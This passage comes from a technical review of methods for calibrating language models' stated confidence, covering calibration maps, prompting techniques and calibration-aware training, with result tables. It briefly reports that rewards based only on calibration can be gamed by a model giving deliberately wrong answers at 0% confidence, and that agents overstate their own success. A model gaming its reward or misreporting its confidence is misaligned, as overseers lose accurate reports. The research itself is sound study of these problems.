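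The example from the first section shows how the maps differ. Answers given at 95% confidence were right 80% of the time, and answers given at 60% were right 70% of the time. If its 100 answers are used as the held-out set, a temperature of almost exactly 2 gives the lowest log loss.

| Map | 95% becomes | 60% becomes | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.1975 |
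| Temperature scaling ($T$ = 2.0) | 81% | 55% | 0.07 | 0.1890 |
| Platt scaling ($a$ = 0.21, $b$ = 0.76) | 80% | 70% | 0 | 0.1800 |
| Binning or isotonic regression | 80% | 70% | 0 | 0.1800 |

A temperature above 1 moves every confidence towards 50%. It corrects the 95% but lowers the 60%, which was already too low. The other maps fit both groups exactly, which is easy with only two values. Their ECE is zero on the answers used to fit them, but it would be higher on new questions.

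### Which maps work for language models

For image classifiers, temperature scaling worked best. On CIFAR-100, a test with 100 kinds of image, it lowered the ECE of one network that Guo and colleagues tested from 0.165 to 0.013. Histogram binning lowered it to 0.027 and isotonic regression to 0.050.

Stated confidence from small language models gives a different result. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, fitted three maps to eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, with 200 held out from each. The table shows five of the 22 combinations of model and question set.

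| Model and dataset | Accuracy | AUROC before | ECE before | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | ECE, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.516 | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.509 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 69.2% | 0.581 | 0.211 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.629 | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.101 |
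| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.519 | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Platt scaling lowered the ECE in 21 of the 22 cases and did better than temperature scaling in 15. Temperature scaling failed badly for the weakest models because it cannot lower a confidence above 50% to 50% or less. Such a confidence has positive log-odds, which stay positive when divided by any temperature. Shen proves that if a model always states more than 50% confidence and is right less than half the time, its ECE after temperature scaling must exceed 0.5 minus its accuracy. For Gemma 3 1B on ARC, this lower bound is 0.245. In eight cases, the search ended at the highest temperature allowed, 100, with an ECE between 0.002 and 0.030 above the bound. Platt scaling has no such bound because its shift $b$ can be negative.

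The 50% floor applies only to a single stated number. Dividing the logits of many tokens by a high temperature spreads the probability over all of them, so even the top token's probability can fall well below 50%. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, scaled the logits of Llama 3.1 8B's answer tokens on GSMHard, a harder version of the GSM8K mathematics problems. The model solved only 35% of the problems, but a temperature of 2.37 cut its ECE from 0.622 to 0.091.

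*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also found temperature scaling generally ineffective on a quite different task, revising program code. Replacing Platt scaling with binning or isotonic regression changed the ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03. Platt scaling is therefore a reasonable default for stated confidence, and using either alternative instead makes little difference if there are enough labelled answers.

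A small number of labelled answers can be enough, and Ma and colleagues saw large improvements with 50. Harder questions needed fewer because they produce more mistakes. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only two or three mistakes in 50 answers, which is too few to show how overconfident it is. Binning needs more data than the two-parameter maps because it estimates the accuracy of each bin separately. With 25 answers in a bin and a true accuracy of 70%, the estimate has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

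### What a map cannot repair

A strictly increasing map preserves the order of the confidences, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. After Platt scaling, Gemma 3 1B had an ECE of 0.030 on ARC, but its AUROC was still 0.516. A reader learns little more from the corrected confidence than that the model is right about a quarter of the time.

These methods can change the ranking of answers by confidence in three cases. Isotonic regression can merge different confidences, which creates ties and may change the AUROC. Platt scaling reverses the ranking if the fitted slope $a$ is negative. Ma and colleagues found this with P(True) from Qwen3 4B on one dataset, though Shen found a positive slope in all 22 cases. Temperature scaling of complete logits can change which of two questions has the more confident answer when there are more than two options. For example, one question might split 50% and 50%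 between two options, and another 48%, 26% and 26% among three. At a temperature of 0.5, the first question's top option stays at 50%, while the second's rises to 63%.

No map can add information that the original number lacks. If a model only states 80%, 90% or 95%, mapping leaves at most three different confidences. Isotonic regression often reduces the number of different values. In Shen's tests, models used 20.2 different values on average, and isotonic regression reduced these to 5.3.

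This limits what an application can do with the corrected number. Shen looked for cut-offs above which a model could answer alone, with 95% certainty that at most 20% of those answers would be wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and dataset had such a cut-off, and none did when the limit was 10%. The test was this strict partly because it used only 200 held-out questions.

A map can also fail on a new kind of question. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out and test questions come from the same distribution, which is rarely true once people use a model for new purposes. For Qwen2.5 7B, Shen's best temperature was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. The first leaves a stated confidence of 95% at 95%, and the second lowers it to 58%. Across the 14 combinations of model and dataset where temperature scaling could work, the average ECE was 0.157 with one shared temperature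 and 0.072 with a separate temperature for each combination.

A map fitted on one dataset can make calibration worse on another. Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic maps to the answer-token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 82% of the GSM8K problems. The map fitted on GSM8K lowered the ECE on GSMHard by 0.209. But the map fitted on GSMHard raised the ECE on GSM8K by 0.189, because it was fitted on harder problems, where the model makes far more mistakes.

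The direction of the error also affects how well a correction transfers between datasets. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) swapped Platt maps among three datasets and found that a map fitted on another dataset occasionally did better than one fitted on the target dataset. This happened when the target's bias was too weak for its own map to learn a reliable correction and the other dataset had a stronger bias in the same direction.

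A small set of labelled answers from a new subject can correct much of the miscalibration there. *Pinocchio* (2026) tested a separate program that estimates the confidence of other models, on subjects left out of its training. Platt scaling with about 100 labelled answers from the new subject reduced the ECE from 0.271 to 0.050. The program also ranked answers less well on unfamiliar subjects, and Platt scaling could not correct that. Researchers who calibrate agents before a debate face the same difficulty with transfer, because a correction fitted to questions with an answer key may not work for a debater's estimate of its chance of winning.

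### Asking for several answers

Changing the prompt can alter confidence more on some questions than on others, so it can improve discrimination as well as calibration. One of the oldest methods draws on psychological research in which people became less overconfident after considering alternatives. Tian and colleagues asked models for their two or four best guesses, with a probability for each, and used the guess with the highest probability. This takes one model call and a slightly longer reply.

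Asking for four guesses instead of one reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of all five models tested on SciQ's science questions, from 0.196–0.265 to 0.048–0.151. The ECE also fell for all five on TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, where the models were already fairly well calibrated, it changed little or rose slightly.

Asking GPT-4 for four guesses instead of one on SciQ reduced the ECE from 0.201 to 0.056. Temperature scaling, which needs labels, reduced the single-guess ECE only to 0.084. But when Tian and colleagues applied temperature scaling to both, the Brier score was worse with four guesses (0.185) than with one (0.165). Their measure of ranking, which tracks accuracy as a system answers more of the questions, was also worse, falling from 0.843 to 0.815. Asking for four guesses lowered the confidences to about the right level but made them less informative.

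A newer test found improvements in both calibration and discrimination. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for its two most likely labels in four text-classification tasks. Compared with asking for a single label and confidence, this lowered the average ECE from 0.235 to 0.202 and raised the AUROC from 0.661 to 0.689, but used about a third more tokens. The evidence therefore supports the method as a way to lower confidence with little computation, while its effect on discrimination depends on the model and task.

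### Asking why the answer might be wrong

A reviewer who looks for reasons to approve a piece of work may overlook its flaws. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested this idea on agents (models that carry out a task in many steps) working on software. After an agent finished its work, a reviewing agent estimated the chance that it had succeeded. In one version of the prompt, the reviewer first had to search for bugs and ways the solution could fail.

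The search reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for the GPT agent and from 0.37 to 0.24 for the Claude agent. The AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini, but it stayed at about 0.55 for GPT, so the prompt mostly lowered GPT's stated confidence without making it better at distinguishing successes from failures.

The adversarial reviewers also took more steps, averaging 23.4 instead of 12.7, and each review cost $0.52 instead of $0.23. Some of the improvement may come from the extra checking, which a neutral prompt might also produce if it demanded equally long reviews.

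Asking a model to reassess its answer doesn't always improve calibration. Meyer and colleagues asked two models to state a confidence with each trivia answer, then asked in a separate call for the probability that the answer was true. The ECE rose from 0.029 for the first estimate to 0.133 for the second with DeepSeek Flash, and from 0.048 to 0.075 with Claude Sonnet 5. Averaging the first confidence with the agreement among three further samples did not reliably help either.

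They also asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from 100%. Compared with the direct question, this changed the scores by an average of 0.043 for DeepSeek and 0.066 for Claude, and moved 4% to 6% of the answers across an 80% cut-off. Each model made fewer than ten mistakes, too few to show which wording is better, but cut-offs for stated confidence clearly depend on the prompt, as they do for token probabilities.

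### Estimating confidence before answering

A model tends to be more confident in an answer that appears as its own, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reduced this effect by presenting the answer as the user's. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) instead measures confidence before the model answers. In its method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, the model is given ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly. It then answers them in a separate call. The estimate adds one call for every ten questions.

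They tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology questions at three levels. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert ones from GPQA, a set written by specialists. The ECE in the table is the average of their results for the nine combinations of subject and level.

| Method | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
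| Answer and confidence together | 0.270 | 0.332 | 0.232 |
| Several guesses with probabilities | 0.172 | 0.163 | 0.217 |
| Ten answers, then an estimate of how many are right | 0.247 | 0.387 | 0.179 |
| Estimate without answering | 0.145 | 0.138 | 0.132 |

Compared with asking for the answer and confidence together, the reduction was 58% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 43% for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues report the 58% reduction as GPT-4o's, but the published averages for the two models are swapped in places.

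The last row is most fairly compared with the third, because both methods ask for a count out of ten. They differ only in whether the model answers the questions first. Leaving the answers out lowered the ECE of all three models, which is consistent with ownership bias.

The improvement came from hard questions. On high-school biology, where the models were right about 90% of the time or more, the ECE rose from 0.021 to 0.103 for Llama, from 0.023 to 0.113 for Claude and from 0.029 to 0.061 for GPT-4o. A method that lowers every estimate by a similar amount would have this effect, since it reduces calibration error only where a model is overconfident and increases it elsewhere. However, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's estimates followed the difficulty of the questions more closely, while those of the other two models stayed fairly flat.

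In this form, the method can't improve discrimination between single answers, because it gives one number for ten questions and so can't show which of the ten answers is wrong. The paper therefore reports no AUROC.

### Dividing by the confidence in alternatives

Models often give high confidence to several answers that cannot all be true. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that knows nothing about an actor. It may assign 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They call this tendency suggestibility, and found that a model's total confidence across competing answers was higher on average for questions it got wrong.

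Their remedy is to have the model write alternatives to its answer, called distractors, and rate its confidence in each in a separate call. Dividing the confidence in the main answer by the total for all the answers corrects for suggestibility. If the model gives 0.9 to its answer and 0.6 and 0.3 to two alternatives, the total is 1.8 and the corrected confidence is 0.9 / 1.8, or 0.5.

The plain sum is right only if the three answers exclude one another. An alternative might just rephrase the main answer, or two alternatives might mean the same. The full formula therefore gives each alternative $c$ two weights:

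$$\hat{f}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \max\Bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} f(c)\, w_{\text{unique}}(c)\, w_{\text{contra}}(c)\Bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the original confidence and $c_0$ is the main answer. The weights come from a small language model that estimates the probability that one statement implies or contradicts another. The weight $w_{\text{contra}}$ is the probability that the alternative $c$ contradicts the main answer, averaged over both orders of the two statements. The weight $w_{\text{unique}}$ is one divided by the sum of the probabilities that each alternative, including $c$ itself, implies $c$, so two alternatives with the same meaning get a weight of one half each.

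The result of 0.5 assumes that both weights are 1 for both alternatives. If the alternative at 0.6 only rephrased the main answer, its $w_{\text{contra}}$ would be close to 0, the total would be 1.2, and the corrected confidence would be 0.75. If the two alternatives meant the same thing, the total would be 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 1.35, and the corrected confidence would be 0.67.

The divisor is never below 1, so the method can't raise a confidence. If a model gives 0.4 to its answer and 0.1 to each of two alternatives, the 0.4 stays unchanged, because the unassigned probability may reflect the chance that all three are wrong.

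The complete method, DINCo, averages the corrected confidence with agreement among repeated samples. If three of five samples match the main answer, a corrected confidence of 0.5 becomes (0.5 + 0.6) / 2, or 0.55. Wang and Stengel-Eskin used five alternatives and five samples, and compared the result with agreement among ten samples. In most of their tests, the original confidence was P(True). Each table cell gives the ECE and then the AUROC. The open models answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, and the commercial models answered about 1,000 from SimpleQA, a harder set of short factual questions.

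| Model | P(True) | Ten samples | P(True) divided by total | DINCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.233 / 0.780 | 0.084 / 0.806 | 0.177 / 0.835 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189 / 0.826 | 0.065 / 0.808 | 0.168 / 0.845 | 0.044 / 0.864 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.300 / 0.702 | 0.303 / 0.713 | 0.218 / 0.791 | 0.121 / 0.817 |
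| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.170 / 0.748 | 0.105 / 0.662 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

Division improved calibration and discrimination for all six models. It can change the ranking of answers because the divisor differs between questions. If two answers both start at 0.9, the one with plausible alternatives ends up lower. Averaging with agreement raised the AUROC further in every case, although it worsened the ECE of the smallest Qwen model.

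Without the weights, alternatives that rephrase the main answer count against it, even when it is right. Removing the weights raised the ECE for Qwen3 8B after division from 0.171 to 0.358, which is worse than with no correction.

Asking for each guess's probability in a separate call also matters, because a model that lists its guesses and probabilities in one reply can use arithmetic to make the probabilities add up to 100%, which hides the inconsistency. GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.338 and an AUROC of 0.632 when it gave ten guesses in one reply.

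DINCo takes much more computation than having the model state a single number. For Qwen3 8B, it took 32% more computation than drawing ten samples, mainly because the model has to rate each alternative. Even 100 samples, which took 7.6 times as much computation as DINCo, did not match its results.

Much of the method's benefit depends on token probabilities, which it uses both for P(True) and to find likely alternatives. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested a text-only version that replaces P(True) with stated numbers. For GPT-4.1, its ECE was 0.161, still better than that of ten samples, but its AUROC was 0.605, below both P(True) (0.644) and ten samples (0.750). For Gemini, its ECE was 0.079 and its AUROC was 0.697, again below ten samples (0.748). Users who see only text can therefore expect better calibration from this method, but plain repeated sampling may rank answers better.

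### Weighting the digits of a stated number

Someone who has token probabilities but can't afford ten calls can get more out of a single stated number. Merdjanovska and colleagues weight its digits by their token probabilities, and for a two-digit percentage the formula is

$$\hat{c} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\, P(x_1 = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\, P(x_2 = d)$$

where $x_1$ is the first digit and $x_2$ the second. Suppose the model writes "95" after giving 70% to a first digit of 9 and 30% to an 8, and then 60% to a second digit of 5 and 40% to a 0. The first sum is 87 and the second is 3, so the confidence is 90%.

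The formula is an approximation because the second digit's probabilities depend on the first digit. The model computed them after writing a 9, and they might differ after an 8. If the model would always follow an 8 with a 0, the exact average would be 0.7 × 93 + 0.3 × 80, or 89.1%. Computing the exact average would take another pass through the model for each possible first digit. The error is usually small because the first digit counts for ten times as much as the second. The formula also assumes that every digit is a separate token, which is not true of all models.

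Digit weighting raised Qwen3-32B's average AUROC across four classification datasets from 0.661 to 0.670, but its ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. The model remains just as overconfident, so a map is still necessary. Asking for two guesses improved both measures more but took somewhat more compute. Averaging the stated confidence over four samples raised the AUROC to 0.678 but took four times as much compute as digit weighting, which needs no extra call.

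Digit weighting helps mainly by producing more distinct confidence values, which allows much finer cut-offs. Qwen3-32B stated between 8 and 12 different confidences on each dataset, while digit weighting produced between 630 and 2,227. On SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, a system using the stated numbers could reach 97.9% accuracy by rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its answers. It had no cut-off just above that, so it had to reject 39.7% to reach 98%. With digit weighting, it had to reject only 28.1%.

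## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Calibration maps and better prompts leave the model unchanged. A developer with access to the weights can instead train the model to state better-calibrated confidence. The training signal must depend on the stated confidence, but the usual reward for reasoning models does not.

### A reward that includes the confidence

That reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, like the grading of most tests. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p$ whatever confidence the model states, so training on this reward gives the model no incentive to report doubt.

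Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence $q$ from the reward for a correct answer:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared error is the answer's Brier score, so the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The average reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60%, the reward is 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, an average of 0.36. If the model states 95%, the reward is 0.9975 when the answer is right and −0.9025 when it is wrong, an average of 0.2375. The ordinary reward would average 0.6 in both cases.

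The model still gets a higher expected reward by choosing the answer more likely to be correct, because $p^2$ grows with $p$. If one answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has a 30% chance, the model can expect a reward of 0.36 from the first and at most 0.09 from the second.

The squared error alone would not have this property, because a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected penalty of 0.24 even when the model states 60%. Damani and colleagues warn that two earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, can be exploited in this way.

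Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it can't replace the squared error here. With log loss, the answer at 60% would have an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.673, or −0.073, and the deliberately wrong answer would again do better, with a reward of 0. A larger reward for correctness would reduce this problem but not remove it. Log loss has no upper limit, so there would always be some low value of $p$ at which a deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward. The squared error never exceeds 1, so a reward of 1 for correctness is just large enough.

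### From labelled confidence to reinforcement learning

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, which predates the experiments, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) called reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled than their own method, though theirs was easier to run. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 of its own answers to addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with a confidence equal to GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. These labels are crude, since "10 × 10 = 100" would get a low confidence if GPT-3 usually failed at multiplying two-digit numbers.

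"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" describes training GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, then testing it on other kinds of arithmetic. GPT-3's answers were kept fixed, so the training could not change its accuracy. On problems with several acceptable answers, the expected calibration error (ECE, computed with equally many answers in each bin) was 0.164, compared with 0.311 for a constant confidence chosen on the training problems. On multiplication and division, the ECE was 0.190, worse than the constant's 0.085. GPT-3 was underconfident on the problems with several acceptable answers because they were much easier than its training problems.

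Damani and colleagues used the reward to train the Qwen2.5 7B base model, in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). For each question, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence. The training algorithm samples several responses to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

They trained one model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They trained another model on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with the ordinary reward, and with a second 7B model trained to judge the ordinary-reward model's answers.

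| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

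Compared with the ordinary reward, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point and removed most of the calibration error. The second-model approach did about as well as RLCR on HotpotQA and ranked answers better in mathematics, but it requires training and running a separate 7B model.

The ordinary reward also lowered the ECE, but only by making the answers more accurate. On HotpotQA, the model trained with it had a Brier score and an ECE of 0.37. A model that is right 63% of the time would get these values by always stating 100%. The base model's mean confidence was at most 93%, so training seems to have raised confidence to 100% even though the reward depended only on correctness.

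Most of RLCR's improvement on HotpotQA comes from the reward rather than from the written analysis of uncertainty. When the trained model skipped the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09, and its responses averaged 113 tokens instead of 249. Asking the model trained with the ordinary reward to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Training the probabilities of the confidence numbers

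Reinforcement learning scores one written number at a time. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the squared error to every number the model could have written. After the model's answer and the word "Confidence:", they read the probability $w_i$ of each number $i$ from 0 to $N$, rescale these probabilities to add up to one, and minimise

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N} w_i \left(z - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

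This is the average Brier score over the numbers the model might state. An average can't be lower than its lowest term, so the model does best by putting all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. If that chance is 66.7%, the best number is 67.

The method needs only one answer per question, marked right or wrong, and no estimate of the model's success rate. Li and colleagues trained three post-trained models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which took about four minutes on four graphics processors. Llama used a scale from 0 to 100 for confidence, and the other two used a scale from 0 to 9. The table shows the results on new HotpotQA questions.

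| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.2% | 33.2% | 0.480 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.0% | 28.6% | 0.631 | 0.421 |
| Ministral 8B | 31.6% | 30.4% | 0.677 | 0.103 |

Calibration improved greatly for Llama and Ministral, with a small loss of accuracy, but Qwen was still badly miscalibrated. For Llama, a simple classifier that used the model's final activations came close to the full method. Its average ECE over five datasets was 0.131, compared with 0.108 for the full method.

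### Correcting the effects of preference training

Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models prefer replies with high confidence scores, tried two corrections. Neither needs an answer key. In the first, they train the reward model further on pairs of replies, giving each reply once with a high score $h$ and once with a low score $l$. For a preferred reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$, the loss is

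$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h) - R(y_c,l)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l) - R(y_r,h)\bigr).$$

The reward model thus learns to favor high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. The second correction leaves the reward model alone. It scores the reply without its confidence, giving $\hat r$, and then adjusts the score using a running average $\Delta$ of earlier rewards and the stated confidence $s$ (from 0 to 1):

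$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \Delta)\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A reply that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. A reply that scores one point below average loses 0.8 at 90% and gains 0.8 at 10%.

The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B without written reasoning, averaged over the six datasets that Leng and colleagues used. The third row is the fairest comparison because its training prompts also asked for confidence, but the reward was uncorrected.

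| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 |
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 |
| Corrected reward model | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 |
| Corrected reward calculation | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.542 |

Both corrections lowered the ECE while barely reducing accuracy, but they lowered it much less than methods that use an answer key did, and the AUROC stayed close to chance. One reason may be that neither correction is a proper scoring rule. The first trains the reward model to distinguish high confidence from low, but not to judge which high number is right. The second correction's adjustment is linear in $s$, so the reward is always highest at 0% or 100%, even for a reply only slightly better than average.

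Xiao and colleagues correct models' calibration after preference training, using the probabilities of answer letters instead of stated confidence. They trained four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with ordinary log loss on the correct letter. On new questions from the same sources, average ECE fell from 0.174 to 0.045 and accuracy rose from 57.8% to 60.0%. Temperature scaling reduced ECE only to 0.080. They call the method calibration-aware fine-tuning, although adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference. Log loss is a proper score, so it already penalises a model that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong letter.

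A second version includes the penalty and also trains the model on the text of the questions. Accuracy on the same sources rose much further, to 77.9%, with an ECE of 0.083.

### Why the numbers stay bunched

A calibration reward can correct a model's average confidence and still leave it stating only a few different confidence values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trace this to the confidences a model states before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and confidences were clustered near the top of the scale for both wrong and right answers.

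Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually writes. If all the sampled responses to a hard question state 95%, nothing in the comparison between them reveals that 30% would have earned more. Wang and colleagues express this through the gradient, which determines how strongly training changes the model. Let $w_i$ again be the probability of number $i$, $u_i$ its expected reward (here, minus the expected squared error) and $J$ the average reward over all numbers. The gradient for the logit of number $i$ is

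$$w_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Training hardly raises the probability of a number the model rarely states, even if its reward is much better, because its $w_i$ is small. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% with probability 0.98 and 30% with probability 0.02. The expected reward is −0.6325 for stating 95% and −0.21 for stating 30%, and the gradient for 30% is about 0.008. If the model stated both numbers equally often, the gradient would be 0.106, about 13 times as large. With the original probabilities, a group of eight sampled responses would contain no 30% about 85% of the time. The ConfTuner loss avoids this sampling problem by scoring every number at once, but its gradient has the same form, so it is still small for rarely stated numbers.

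When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not improve, and the model kept stating only a few different confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each training question and compute the share $s_x$ that are right. Each response then gets the target confidence

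$$c^* = \tfrac{1}{2}s_x + \tfrac{1}{2}z.$$

If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The average target is still 60%, the true success rate, but the targets also train the model to distinguish its right responses from its wrong ones.

The model always solves some questions and never solves others, so 61% of the confidence targets are exactly 0% or 100%. To keep the model's stated confidence from bunching at those two values, Wang and colleagues select the same number of responses for each target value. The model learns the confidence from every response, but learns the reasoning and the answer only from correct responses, so that training doesn't reinforce its mistakes.

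They trained on mathematics and tested on eight mathematics sets and eight unfamiliar ones, mostly trivia and reading comprehension.

| Training of Qwen3 8B | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Ordinary reward | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
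| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Combining CalibSFT with reinforcement learning gave the best results on every measure except accuracy on the unfamiliar sets. CalibSFT alone lowered the AUROC on those sets, so it improved the overall level of stated confidence more than the ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning improved the ranking. CalibSFT also helped four other reinforcement-learning methods. Across all five methods, it reduced the average ECE on the unfamiliar sets from 0.319 to 0.181, and accuracy rose slightly with each method.

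The remaining error is large. On the unfamiliar sets, the Brier score was 0.311 with RLCR and 0.232 with the supervised stage added. Always stating 50% would score 0.250, so only the combined training did better than that, and only slightly.

Unlike CalibSFT, an earlier warm-up stage lowered accuracy on unfamiliar subjects. Damani and colleagues first trained their mathematics model on 500 uncertainty analyses written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Calibration improved, but accuracy on those subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the warm-up.

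### Learning from repeated samples

Sampling a model ten times gives useful information about its confidence, but takes ten times the computation. In a preregistered experiment, Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that reflects this information after a single answer. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers determined the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Cacioli calls this signal self-consistency, but it requires an answer key because it counts correct answers, not just matching ones.

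To keep the model from learning wrong answers, the plan also limited training to questions for which the most common of the ten answers was right. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high targets, and the model learned to state high confidence regardless of the question.

| Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 new trivia questions | Accuracy | AUROC | Share of confidences near the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
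| Before training | 57.2% | 0.554 | 97.7% |
| Planned training, with the filter | 49.6% | 0.509 | 98.4% |
| Later training, without the filter | 49.7% | 0.774 | 49.8% |

Under the rules set in advance, the result was negative and should have ended the project. Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 from the model's token probabilities before training. In a control run with the targets shuffled among the questions, the AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement depended on the right targets and not just on practice with the format.

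The repaired model almost always states a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the 494 answers it gave 5% and 77.1% of the 498 it gave 95%. The paper reports no ECE, but these two groups imply one of about 0.18. Confidence is too low in the first group and too high in the second by almost the same amount, so average overconfidence is close to zero. A calibration map that replaced 5% with 22% and 95% with 77% would remove most of the remaining calibration error.

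The loss of 7.5 points of accuracy complicates the comparison because the trained model was judging different answers. The repair also came after the failure was known and used one small model and one training run, so it needs replication. On MMLU, which was not used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Measured accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, an implausibly large gain from training on trivia. The reply format also changed, and the experiment used a different program to read each format, so the gain may not reflect better knowledge.

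The failure does suggest that a model can't learn when to state low confidence from training examples that nearly all have high confidence. Wang and colleagues balance their targets for the same reason.

### New subjects and formats

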